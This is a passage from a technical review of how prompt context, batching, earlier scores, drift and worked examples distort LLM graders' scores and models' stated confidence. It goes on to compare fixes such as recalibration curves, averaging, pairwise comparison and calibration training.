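| Qwen3-32B, science answers | 10.3% | 4.7% | 0.842 | 0.831 |

In the five smaller models, batching changed AUROC by between −0.033 and +0.010. In the larger models, it raised AUROC on comments, because these models gave many comments the same level when scoring them one at a time, and ties lower AUROC. Someone who checked a batched grader against human labels would probably have approved it.

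This is possible because two sets of decisions can be equally accurate while making different mistakes. If $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the shares of wrong decisions in two batchings, and $e_{AB}$ is the share of items that both get wrong, then the share of decisions that differ is

$$e_A + e_B - 2e_{AB}$$

Suppose a model grades the same 100 student answers twice, in different batches each time, and misgrades 25 answers each time, 15 of them in both runs. Accuracy is 75% both times, but 20 grades differ. The grades for those 20 answers depend on which other answers were in the same prompt.

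Batching can also shift the overall level of the scores. The small Gemma 4 model flagged 49% of the comments as harmful when it graded them one at a time, but only 31% in batches. Batching changes decisions much less when the items are easy to judge. On the reviews, where the models' star ratings had an AUROC of 0.96, a new batch changed whether an item got at least four stars for only 3% to 4% of the items, although it changed the exact number of stars for 16% to 21%.

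### Order, position and neighbours

A new random batch changes the item's neighbours, the order in which they appear and the position of the item itself. Xie and Alanwar separated these by changing some and keeping the others. Reshuffling a batch, for example, changes the order and the position but keeps the neighbours. If scores differ more between two random batches than between two orders of the same batch, the extra difference must come from the neighbours. Writing $G$ for half the average squared difference between an item's scores in two prompts,

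$$V_{\text{neighbours}} = G_{\text{new batch}} - G_{\text{reshuffled}}$$

Xie and Alanwar based this calculation on finer underlying scores, which they inferred with a statistical model, rather than on the grades the models wrote. The order of the neighbours accounted for 42% to 69% of the variation between batches, the item's position for 9% to 32%, and the choice of neighbours for 1% to 25%. The small remainder came from position and neighbours acting together. A follow-up in which the models graded every batch in nine orders gave a more precise figure for the choice of neighbours, 11% to 22%.

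Reordering the other items in a batch changed only 4% of the decisions about the first item, compared with 10% to 12% of the decisions about items in other positions. When the model grades the first item, it has read all 25 texts but hasn't yet written any grades, which suggests that earlier grades influence later ones. To test this, the researchers stopped the model just before it wrote a grade and replaced the grades it had already written with those from another batch. This changed 7% to 23% of the decisions. Replacing the neighbouring texts while keeping the grades changed 9% to 26%.

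Both the texts and the earlier grades matter, but these figures may overstate their separate effects. Replacing only one means the grades no longer belong to the texts, and that mismatch could itself affect the model's decisions. Replacing both, so that they matched again, changed 9% to 22% of the decisions, less than the sum of the two separate effects.

### Why small shifts change many decisions

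The scores changed only modestly compared with the number of decisions that changed. A two-point shift can change a decision only if the score lies within two points of the threshold. A four-point shift can affect about twice as many items, so the number of changed decisions grows in proportion to the size of the shifts. The variance due to context grows with the square of the shifts, so doubling the shifts quadruples that variance.

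Changed decisions therefore grow with the square root of the variance. If the scores follow a bell curve, the threshold is at the median, and the surroundings contribute a share $D$ of the total variance, then

$$\text{share of decisions that change} = \frac{\arccos(1-D)}{\pi} \approx \frac{\sqrt{2D}}{\pi}$$

When the other material in the prompt explains 1% of the variance in scores, a share most evaluators would ignore, it still changes 4.5% of the decisions. When it explains 10%, it changes 14.4%. Fewer decisions change when the threshold is further from the middle.

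Averaging an item's scores over nine independent contexts divides the variance due to context by nine, but because of the square root, it divides the number of changed decisions only by about three. A majority vote does worse than an average because it ignores how far each score was from the threshold. When Xie and Alanwar took the majority over nine orders of each batch, 52% to 60% of the changes between batches remained, despite nine times as many runs. This is partly because all nine orders contain the same neighbours, so reordering cannot remove the neighbours' effect.

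Taking a majority vote over different batches varies an item's neighbours, but the result can still differ from the grade the item gets alone. Grades from a single random batch differed from that grade on 11% to 20% of the comments and science answers, and the majority vote over fifteen random batches differed on 8% to 18%. Batching must therefore have a consistent effect on particular items as well as a random one. The grade given alone is not necessarily better. Where the two grades differed, the majority vote matched the human label more often in four of the ten combinations of model and task. But a user shouldn't mix the two kinds of grade in one ranking.

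Trusting a grade only when the model seems sure of it doesn't help much. Among items with a clear decision when graded alone, 6% to 21% of decisions still changed between batches, compared with 14% to 38% among doubtful items. Smaller batches don't help much either. Even with only five items per prompt, 9% to 16% of decisions differed from those made when the items were graded alone.

The study did not have models rate their own answers. The same problem may well arise when someone asks 25 questions in one prompt and wants a confidence for each, because the model writes each number after the earlier ones. Until somebody tests this, asking for each confidence separately is safer.

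### Earlier scores left in the prompt

Some software has a model revise a text until a grader accepts it, and the score from the previous round often stays in the grader's prompt. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects the new score in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. Eight models graded 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the mark for acceptance, under three conditions. In the first, the prompt didn't mention earlier rounds. In the second, it called the text a revision. In the third, it also gave an attempt number and a random earlier score between 0 and 3.99. The texts were the same in all three conditions, and the earlier score contained no information about them.

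The table compares the third condition with the first:

| Grader | Change in average score | Change in share accepted (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

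The drop in the average score is statistically clear for every model except Llama 3.1 8B, though for Llama 3.3 70B it is too small to matter. The drop isn't necessarily a sign of poor reasoning, because the models didn't know that the earlier score was random, and a person who heard that a colleague had rejected a text might also mark it lower. But it does mean that a text scored 4 when the prompt includes an earlier score differs in quality from a text scored 4 without one.

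It is less clear whether the scores move towards the earlier number. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 almost always gave scores starting with 5 when it saw no earlier score, and scores starting with 4 when it saw one, whether that earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. On a summary, though, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new score by about 0.27 points. The third condition also adds two things to the second, the earlier score and the attempt number. A version with an irrelevant number in place of the earlier score would help isolate the cause, but the study didn't include one.

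Kapetanovic and colleagues also tried telling the grader to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and notes about revisions. These results cover only one model, GPT-4.1, and one text, the summary. Including an earlier score lowered the new one by 0.43 points without this instruction and by 0.46 points with it. With the instruction, the size of the earlier score no longer mattered, but its presence still lowered the new score. Asking the model to analyse the text step by step before scoring increased the drop to 0.63 points.

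The warning worked better when the grader had to choose a label. GPT-4.1 sorted 219 business messages into three classes, and the prompt gave a wrong class as the earlier verdict. Without the warning, the wrong verdict lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the prompt contained the wrong verdict.

The warning was only a partial fix on another 222 messages, which an older classifier had labelled wrongly. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the errors when the prompt left out the old label and 11.3% when the prompt included it. With the warning, the figures rose to 29.7% and 22.5%. Deleting the earlier score or label from the prompt is simpler and more reliable.

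### The rest of the document

The text around a mistake can also affect how much the mistake lowers the score. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) gave seven models two copies of a Wikipedia passage that differed in one sentence, for example by an added "not". The models scored how similar the copies were in meaning, from 0 to 100. When the researchers put the same two versions of the sentence into a passage from an unrelated article, the scores rose in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and type of change, by up to 9.7 points.

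The surrounding sentences here belong to the documents the model is comparing, so this isn't quite the same kind of context effect. An added "not" may contradict other sentences in a passage on the same subject, so it arguably changes the meaning more there. The effect of position is harder to justify. GPT-4o and Gemma 4 gave scores up to 5 or 6 points lower when the changed sentence was in the first half of the passage. For the other five models, all recent commercial models, position changed scores by about one point at most.

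### Irrelevant text and maximum confidence

*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that surrounding text changes a model's confidence in its own work. The researchers had Qwen3-32B reason about 500 mathematics problems, cut off the last 64 tokens of the reasoning, and inserted a request for its confidence in the partial solution. The model chose one of ten classes, the highest of which, "almost certain", stood for 90% to 100%. The researchers kept the problem and the reasoning the same but changed what came before them, using either extracts from Shakespeare's plays or an earlier turn in which the model solved a different problem.

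In a second version of the test, the model gave a score from 0 to 99, and in a third it received only the first half of its reasoning. The table shows how often it gave the highest possible confidence.

| Before the problem | Ten classes | Score from 0 to 99 | Half of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.0% | 85.9% | 38.0% |
| 128 tokens of Shakespeare | 68.0% | 88.4% | 50.3% |
| About 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare | 90.4% | 90.4% | 57.8% |
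| An unrelated problem | 78.4% | 88.8% | 48.6% |

Irrelevant material raised confidence in every version, but how much this matters depends on the scale. With scores from 0 to 99, the model typically wrote 98 or 99, so the change was often a single point, too small to affect which solutions pass any sensible threshold. With classes, it mostly chose between the top two, which are divided at 90%. If a user accepted only "almost certain", 62% of the solutions would pass when the problem appeared alone and 90% would pass when it followed a long passage of Shakespeare.

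The study doesn't report how often these solutions were correct, so it can't show which surrounding material in the prompt led to better-calibrated confidence scores. It also tests only one model, and that model was rating unfinished reasoning.

In ordinary use, irrelevant text also affects reasoning. Rodionov and colleagues found that models reason less about a problem when unrelated text comes before it. On olympiad mathematics, 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare cut gpt-oss-120b's reasoning from about 24,000 tokens to 12,000 and its accuracy from 73.8% to 64.0%. If confidence rises while accuracy falls, both changes worsen calibration, but the study didn't measure confidence and accuracy in the same model. Fable 5 showed a milder version of this in Sánchez's test, where irrelevant documents made its high-confidence answers less accurate but hardly lowered its confidence.

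### Confidence over several turns

Conversations often add new information, which should change a model's confidence. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) uses dialogues in which every turn adds a clue, so confidence should rise with each turn. To find a context effect, researchers need turns that add no new information.

Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, used neutral follow-ups such as a request for more detail. Over five turns, average confidence fell by 3.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and rose by 0.7 for GPT-5.2 and 0.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only Claude's drop was statistically significant, and most of it came from open-ended questions, where its confidence fell from about 87 to 78. On factual questions, no model's confidence changed much.

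This is weak evidence, because each model answered only 15 questions. The large changes in ECE that the study reports are hard to believe. In a control condition, Gemini answered the same questions five times in separate conversations, and its ECE fell from 0.327 the first time to 0.005 the second. Separate conversations share no memory, so the first attempt could not have improved calibration on the second. A third of the questions also had no single correct answer, which makes the ECE doubtful.

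User pressure has a larger effect. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked three small open models a question, then sent a message that tried to talk them out of their answer. They compared the ECE of stated confidence before and after the message:

| ECE of stated confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 → 0.417 | 0.151 → 0.321 | 0.417 → 0.511 |
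| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.436 → 0.582 | 0.202 → 0.355 | 0.339 → 0.458 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.264 → 0.309 | 0.150 → 0.198 | 0.481 → 0.474 |

ECE rose in eight of the nine cases, but unlike in the Shakespeare test, the content changed. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama switched from right answers to wrong ones far more often than the reverse, so at least part of the rise comes from lower accuracy rather than higher confidence in the same answer. Even so, a confidence score that stays at 90 after the user argues with the model deserves less trust than a 90 on the first reply, at least from models of this size.

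A conversation also contains the model's earlier answers, labeled as its own, and that label alone tends to raise its confidence in them. It is therefore best to treat scores from different points in a conversation as different measurements. If a user needs comparable scores, each request should start a new conversation that contains only the question and the answer to be scored.

### Drift over time

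Scores can also change because of *drift*, a change in the grader itself, such as when the provider replaces the model or a colleague edits the instructions. A context effect can make two scores incomparable even when the same model gives them a minute apart. Drift leaves scores from the same day comparable with one another but not with last month's.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured how scores on a scale from 0 to 1 shifted when either the model or the scoring prompt changed, using about 1,500 assistant replies and 1,500 summaries. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised the average score on eight of nine criteria, by 0.02 to 0.07. Giving the original model a stricter scoring prompt lowered the average on eight of the nine, by 0.04 to 0.23. Individual scores changed more often than these averages suggest. Depending on the criterion, 63% to 84% of items kept exactly the same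 score after the model change, and 26% to 78% did with the stricter prompt.

Li calls the first change a version bump, but moving from a Pro model to a Flash model is a bigger step than many silent updates. Models with similar names can differ even more. In the test by Aksoy and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 99% of the longest passage pairs with a negated sentence a similarity score of 90 or more, while GPT-4o did so for only 16%, so a threshold set for one would be useless for the other.

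When average scores fall, the texts may have become worse or the grader may have become stricter. Li's solution is to keep a fixed set of items with human scores and have the current grader rescore them at regular intervals. Since the items don't change, any change in their scores must come from the grader.

The check needs a fair number of items to detect a small shift. With 200 fixed items and one re-scored after every five new texts, it detected the switch to Flash in all 60 simulated runs on assistant replies and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 items and one re-scored after every twenty new texts, it detected the switch in 4 of 60 runs on each type of text. The same approach should work for stated confidence, with a fixed set of questions and answers replacing the human-scored texts.

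### Worked examples as surroundings

Worked examples are also material that surrounds the content, so they can cause context effects of their own. Suppose the score of an answer $x$ with a set of examples $E$ has three parts:

$$s(x, E) = v(x) + a(E) + i(x, E)$$

Here $v(x)$ depends only on the answer, $a(E)$ is a shift that the examples give to every score, and $i(x,E)$ is any further effect they have on this answer. If the prompts for $x$ and $y$ contain the same examples, $a(E)$ cancels when a user compares the two scores. If the prompt for $y$ contains a different set $F$, the difference between the scores also includes $a(E) - a(F)$, which depends on neither answer.

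Suppose a model would give two answers a confidence of 80 without examples, but with examples its score shifts a tenth of the way towards the score in the last one. If both prompts end with an example scored 98, both answers get 81.8. If one prompt ends with a 98 and the other with a 35, the answers get 81.8 and 75.5, a gap of more than six points between two equally doubtful answers. Real models may behave this way to some degree. GPT-3 tended to copy the most recent example, and Xie and Alanwar cite earlier research in which examples biased predictions towards the most common and the most recent labels.

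Even a small effect from the examples could matter when scores are compared with a threshold. Suppose scores vary between answers with a standard deviation of 15 points, and each answer's score varies with a standard deviation of 3 points across sets of examples. The examples then contribute $9/(225+9)$, or about 4%, of the total variance. By the square-root rule, choosing new examples would move about 9% of the answers across a threshold at the median. This is only a rough estimate, because stated confidence clusters on a few round numbers and doesn't follow a bell curve.

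A fixed set of examples avoids this problem but doesn't guarantee comparable scores. It may shift all of them, so a threshold chosen without examples would have to be chosen again, and replacing the set later causes drift. If a model copies the last example outright, a fixed set gives every answer the same, useless score. The term $i(x,E)$ doesn't cancel either. For example, five examples about geography might lower a model's scores on geography but leave its scores on chemistry unchanged. Only a test on questions with known answers can show whether an 80 then means the same in both subjects.

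Choosing new examples for each query can still be worthwhile. The similar cases that Xiao and colleagues retrieved improved the ranking in most comparisons, so the information in them must have outweighed any added noise. A user who retrieves examples could limit the noise by keeping the number of examples, their format and other uninformative features the same. It might also help to put the right and wrong cases in the same order each time where possible. The share of wrong cases should be free to vary, because if a model got four of five similar questions wrong, that is evidence about how it will do on the next one.

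Examples can also enter a prompt by accident. In a long conversation, the earlier questions, answers and confidence scores act as worked examples, and they are different for every new question. When a model grades a batch of items in one prompt, the grades it has already written act as examples too. Giving each item its own prompt, with the same instructions and examples every time, avoids both problems.

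This arrangement costs less than it seems to, because many providers charge less for text repeated at the start of every prompt. Suppose the instructions and examples take up 3,000 tokens, each item takes 100, and repeated text costs a tenth of the normal price. Ignoring the output and the initial charge for storing the repeated text, a prompt with one item then costs as much as 400 tokens at the full rate, instead of 3,100. Putting 25 items in one prompt, without the discount, costs 220 tokens per item. Examples retrieved for each query don't qualify for the discount, because they change from prompt to prompt.

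## Recalibration, averaging, comparison and training

A user can check labelled answers to find out how often an answer scored 80 is right and whether that share is the same in every subject, then correct the scores. Using the same prompt for every item doesn't provide this information. A user can also average several scores, have the model compare answers instead of rating them, or train it to state better scores. Each of these methods can meet some but not all of the three conditions for comparability (equal meaning, correct order and stability).

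### One curve or several

*Recalibration* starts with answers that the user already knows to be right or wrong. The user works out how often the answers at each raw score were right and fits a curve through the results. If 70% of the answers scored 90 were right, every later 90 becomes a 70. A common curve has only two adjustable numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

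Here $p$ is the raw score and $p'$ the corrected one. A negative $a$ lowers every score, and a $b$ between 0 and 1 pulls the scores towards the middle. (A stated 100 first has to become something like 99.5, because the formula has no value for complete certainty.)

Suppose a model states a confidence of 90 for each of 200 answers, 100 in geography and 100 in medicine, and 90 of the geography answers and 50 of the medical ones are right. A single recalibration curve changes all 200 scores to 70, so the two subjects still have the same score, like the history and chemistry answers that all scored 80. Separate curves for each subject give the geography answers 90 and the medical ones 50. Compared with the single curve, they lower the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.17 and raise AUROC from 0.50 to 0.74, although neither changes the order of the answers within its subject.

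Separate curves need labelled answers from every subject, but sometimes only a few. Suppose answers with a given score are right with probability $r$ in one subject, and the single curve misses that figure by $d$. An estimate from $n$ labelled answers in the subject has an expected squared error of $r(1-r)/n$, so it beats the single curve on average once

$$n > \frac{r(1-r)}{d^2}$$

For the medical answers, $r$ is 0.5 and $d$ is 0.2, so seven labelled answers at that score are enough to do better than the single curve. If the single curve were off by only 5 points, more than 100 labelled answers would be needed. With seven answers, the standard error is still 19 points, so a precise estimate requires far more.

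Fitting a separate recalibration curve for each subject can make a score mean the same thing across the subjects that have labels, provided the user knows which subject each new question belongs to. The curves do not make the scores more stable. If rewording the request moves a raw score from 90 to 70, the recalibrated scores still differ. The labels must therefore come from the same model and prompt as the scores being recalibrated.

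### Matching a grader to human markers

A grader's scores have to be calibrated against human scores because there is no right or wrong outcome to fit a curve to. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) have a language model turn the rubric into a checklist, then keep the checklist unchanged so that the grader applies the same criteria to every text. The grader marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites evidence, which software checks against the text where it can. A statistical model fitted to 200 human-scored texts combines the results into a score. The last step adjusts these scores to match the distribution of the human scores. For example, a text that ranks above 80% of the fitted texts gets the score at that point in the human ranking.

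The study measures agreement with people on a scale where 1 is full agreement, 0 is chance, and large disagreements count more than small ones. When GPT-4o mini graded student essays, agreement was 0.458 using the rubric alone and 0.708 using the full method. Fitting the rubric-only scores to the same 200 texts raised their agreement to 0.541, so recalibration alone accounts for about a third of the full method's improvement.

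It is unclear how much of the rest comes from locking the rubric, because the statistical model used several scores per text in the full method but only one in the control. Without the lock, agreement was still 0.677 (standard error 0.045). On summaries, the full method (0.398) and the recalibrated simple scores (0.366) were too close to tell apart, given standard errors of about 0.03 each.

Hong and colleagues note that a new rubric or field may need a new fit. Their method can make a 4 on one essay comparable with a 4 on another essay of the same kind, but not with a 4 on a summary.

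### Averaging repeated scores

Suppose a model's score for an answer is its true chance of being right, plus a bias $b$ that is the same on every attempt, plus random error with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the random errors are independent, the average of $m$ scores has an expected squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}$$

The typical error of an averaged score is the square root of the squared bias plus the squared random error divided by the number of scores. With a bias of 15 points and a random error of 10, it is 18.0 points for one score, 15.3 for the average of ten and 15.0 for the average of a hundred. Ten attempts therefore remove almost all of the error that averaging can remove, but the bias remains. If the bias is 25 points in medicine and zero in geography, averaging makes the scores less noisy but leaves the 25-point mismatch between the two subjects.

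Averaging therefore mainly improves stability, though it can also improve the order by breaking ties, as in Lail and Markham's test of graders. The repeats should vary whatever the user wants to average out, such as the wording or the choice of examples. Anything that stays the same in every repeat acts as part of the bias, which is one reason voting over reordered batches removed less than half of the changes between batches.

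*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) shows that averaging can achieve little when the individual scores contain little information. It averaged ten self-ratings per question from GPT-4.1 mini. On 50 GPQA questions, the averages had a rank correlation of only 0.21 with correctness. On 50 competition mathematics problems, most of which the model got wrong, the average rating was 92. But the software could read the ratings for only three of those problems, so the mathematics result is very weak evidence.

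### Which answer is the model surer of?

Choosing between two answers may be easier than putting a number on one. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, first had a model answer a set of multiple-choice questions. They then showed it two of the questions with its answers and asked which one it was more confident of having answered correctly. Each question went through up to 15 such comparisons with randomly chosen others. Rating systems built for chess and other games then turned the choices into scores. One of these, the Bradley–Terry model, gives every question a strength $s$ and assumes that

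$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

A question with a strength of 3 should win three out of four comparisons with one that has a strength of 1. The method finds the strengths that best fit all the choices, so it still works when some choices are circular, with the model choosing A over B, B over C and C over A.

The study tested five models on 14 sets of questions. Its main measure is the accuracy of the answers that remain after discarding those below a confidence cutoff, averaged over all possible cutoffs. Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.762 with one stated confidence per question, 0.774 when the researchers combined 15 answers and their confidences, and 0.823 with comparisons. The prompt for the single confidence already contained made-up worked examples, so comparisons added to any benefit from those examples. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, comparisons scored only 0.011 higher than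 a single confidence and no higher than combined answers.

Much of the ranking reflects how hard the questions look. When GPT-4o saw only the questions and had to pick the harder one, its average fell from 0.872 to 0.819. That is not far below the 0.840 it reached by stating a confidence for each answer.

Comparisons can improve the ranking of questions by confidence, but they don't produce probabilities. The study's last step rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 1, so the top question in a set gets a 1 however often the model is wrong in that set. For Llama, the average accuracy of retained answers was below 0.5 in abstract algebra and about 0.99 in US foreign policy, so a high rating can't indicate the same accuracy in both. To make ratings comparable across subjects, questions from all of them would have to be compared in one tournament, and the results recalibrated against known answers.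 Even then, a model that is overconfident in its medical answers will also favor them in comparisons.

The computation needed to compare every pair grows quickly, because 1,000 questions form 499,500 pairs. Comparing every answer with one fixed reference takes less computation, but the number of pairs it separates depends on the reference. If 5 of 100 answers rank above the reference and 95 below, the comparisons separate 5 × 95 = 475 of the 4,950 pairs, or about 10%. With a reference in the middle, they separate 2,500 pairs, about half.

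In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) found this pattern among graders. They ranked 22 models by comparing their responses to 750 prompts with those of one reference model, then checked that ranking against one based on comparisons between every pair of models. With DeepSeek-V3 as the grader, the two rankings had a rank correlation (τ) of 0.957 when the reference was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranking model, and 0.818 when it was o3, the strongest. On about 500 of the prompts, o3's response beat every other model's, so those prompts did not help rank the other models.

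The study doesn't cover confidence, but the same arithmetic applies. A model would be more confident about the capital of France than about nearly any other question, so that question would make a poor reference. Several reference questions of middling difficulty would be more useful, and keeping the same ones for every query would put new questions on the existing scale.

### An answer and its rivals

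A model's confidence in one answer is easier to interpret when compared with its confidence in the alternatives. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) illustrates this with the birth year of the actor Kang Ji-hwan. A model that knows nothing about him might give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate prompt, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. The two claims can't both be true, so the total of 120% shows that the model is accepting whichever claim it is given.

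Their method has the model generate rival answers, rates each one in its own prompt, and divides the confidence in the original answer, $c_0$, by the total:

$$c' = \frac{c_0}{\max\bigl(1,\; c_0 + \sum_i w_i c_i\bigr)}$$

If a model gives each of two birth years 60% confidence, the corrected confidence is 50%; with five such years, it is 20%. A small separate model sets the weights $w_i$ by detecting rival answers that repeat one another or don't contradict the original answer. Removing the weights raised Qwen3-8B's ECE on trivia from 0.171 to 0.358.

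The full method averages this corrected confidence with the agreement among repeated answers. On trivia, it lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.240 to 0.097 and raised its AUROC from 0.817 to 0.879, and it did better with ten calls to the model than agreement alone with a hundred. However, this test measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to "yes", rather than a number it wrote.

The version that uses stated confidence is less impressive. On hard factual questions, it gave GPT-4.1 an ECE of 0.161, compared with 0.220 for agreement alone, but its AUROC was lower, at 0.605 versus 0.750. A user without access to token probabilities would get better calibration from this version than from agreement alone, but a worse ranking.

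Rescaling could make scores more comparable across questions, because it lowers them most on subjects where the model gives high confidence to almost any answer. It barely changes the ranking of rival answers to a single question, since each is divided by roughly the same total confidence. It also doesn't correct firm misconceptions. If a model gives 95% to a false answer and almost nothing to the alternatives, the total is about 1 and the score stays at about 95%. Wang and Stengel-Eskin measured calibration separately on each set of questions, so it is still unclear whether a rescaled score of 80% corresponds to the same accuracy on all of them.

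### Training the model to state better numbers

Anyone with access to a model's weights can train it to write different numbers. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, adapt the Brier score for this purpose. When a model is about to write its confidence, it gives each score from 0 to 100 some probability $q_i$. The training penalty is the Brier penalty for each score, weighted by these probabilities:

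$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model gives 90 a probability of 0.7 and 50 a probability of 0.3, the penalty is 0.08 for a right answer and 0.64 for a wrong one. Over many answers that are right with probability $p$, the penalty is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the score closest to $p$. The method therefore needs only right and wrong labels, whereas Lin, Hilton and Evans had to supply a success rate for every type of sum.

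The researchers trained small models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require several steps of reasoning, and tested them on that set and four others:

| | Llama 3.1 8B, ECE | Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC | Qwen2.5 7B, ECE | Qwen2.5 7B, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.688 → 0.738 | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.686 → 0.718 |
| GSM8K | 0.190 → 0.128 | 0.503 → 0.701 | 0.131 → 0.130 | 0.511 → 0.584 |
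| TriviaQA | 0.190 → 0.039 | 0.602 → 0.682 | 0.430 → 0.355 | 0.622 → 0.766 |
| StrategyQA | 0.147 → 0.139 | 0.625 → 0.675 | 0.220 → 0.182 | 0.606 → 0.669 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.377 → 0.196 | 0.543 → 0.574 | 0.479 → 0.348 | 0.652 → 0.693 |

Training raised AUROC on every set for both models, which no order-preserving correction could have done. But Llama's ECE after training was five times as high on TruthfulQA as on TriviaQA, so its scores were far more trustworthy on TriviaQA. Qwen remained badly calibrated even on the kind of question it was trained on.

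Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for good outputs, has a further problem that Wang and colleagues analyse. The model can learn only from the numbers it writes during practice, and the three models they examined stated less than 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. If a model writes score $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, its expected reward for that score is $u_i$ and its average reward is $\bar u$, then the push towards writing that score more often is

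$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar u)$$

Suppose a model is right 30% of the time on some kind of question, and states its confidence as either 95 or 30. Under a Brier reward, answering 30 earns a higher reward on average. Training pushes the model towards 30 about 25 times as strongly if it already writes 30 half the time as it does if it writes 30 only 1% of the time.

In practice, training Qwen3-8B with such a reward lowered its ECE but didn't improve its AUROC. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) similarly reports that training models that read images lowered their ECE without tying their confidence more closely to their reasoning.

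As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose a round of ordinary fine-tuning first, with equal numbers of examples at each confidence level. The target for a response is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the response's own score, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If the model solves a problem 40% of the time, right responses get a target of 70% and wrong ones 20%, so the average target across responses is still 40%.

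With this preparation, ECE after reinforcement learning fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects. The study also comes close to measuring comparability, because it checks whether average confidence rises and falls with accuracy across question sets. The correlation between the two rose from 0.77 to 0.96 across eight mathematics sets, and from 0.51 to 0.73 across eight other sets. Confidence can correlate strongly with accuracy and still be too high or too low, and the ECE of 0.182 shows that it often was on the other subjects.

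### What trained confidence tracks

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, offer an explanation for why training transfers so unevenly. They trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. A classifier attached to the model made the prediction, so it wasn't a written number. The team then compared the prediction with the model's actual accuracy and with its *consistency*, which is high when the model puts nearly all its probability on one option:

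$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

$M$ is the number of options and $H$ is the entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. If a model gives 94% to a wrong option and 2% to each of the other three, its consistency is 0.79 and its accuracy is 0.02.

After training, the predictions correlated with accuracy at 0.73 on average. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical topics it had not trained on, they correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Predictions from models trained on arithmetic also followed consistency more closely when the team tested them on science and medicine. The further a question was from the training data, the closer the prediction tended to be to consistency.

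It makes sense that consistency carries over, because a model can detect how settled its answer is on any subject. But it has to learn from results how often its settled answers are right, and in a subject full of misconceptions, many of them will be wrong. On unfamiliar subjects, a score of 90 from a trained model may therefore mean only that the model would give the same answer again. Equal scores then don't mean the same thing across subjects, for the same reason as with a single recalibration curve. Both recalibration and training need labelled answers from the subjects where people will use the scores.

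Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, measured how often GPT-4.1 mini's repeated answers to a question agreed, then trained it to state the usual accuracy of answers with that level of agreement. Training on three sets of questions reduced ECE from 0.33 to 0.20 on legal questions and from 0.23 to 0.18 on medical ones, neither of which was in the training data. On TruthfulQA, where wrong answers are often consistent, ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.18, although that change wasn't statistically significant.

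In the same study, training a model to compare its confidence in two questions didn't make it better at stating a number for one, and training it to state a number didn't make it better at comparing. Training on both tasks together gave the best ranking on all three new sets. Comparing and rating therefore seem to be partly separate skills, so improving one may not improve the other.

### A test of comparability

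A user can check all three conditions with a few thousand requests. The materials are 200 questions with known answers from each of five subjects, and one stored answer per question from the model. Storing the answers matters because examples in the prompt can change the answers as well as the scores. The model then rates every stored answer, each in its own conversation, under six conditions:

- a plain request with no examples
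- the same request with a fixed set of examples
- an exact repeat of the request with examples
- a different set of examples
- a reworded request
- a long, irrelevant text before the question

The test produces 6,000 ratings. To measure stability, the user picks a threshold, such as 90, and counts how many answers cross it when the condition changes. Running the identical prompt again shows how many answers cross it even when nothing changes. If 3% cross between identical prompts and 12% cross when the examples change, most of the crossings in the second case come from the choice of examples.

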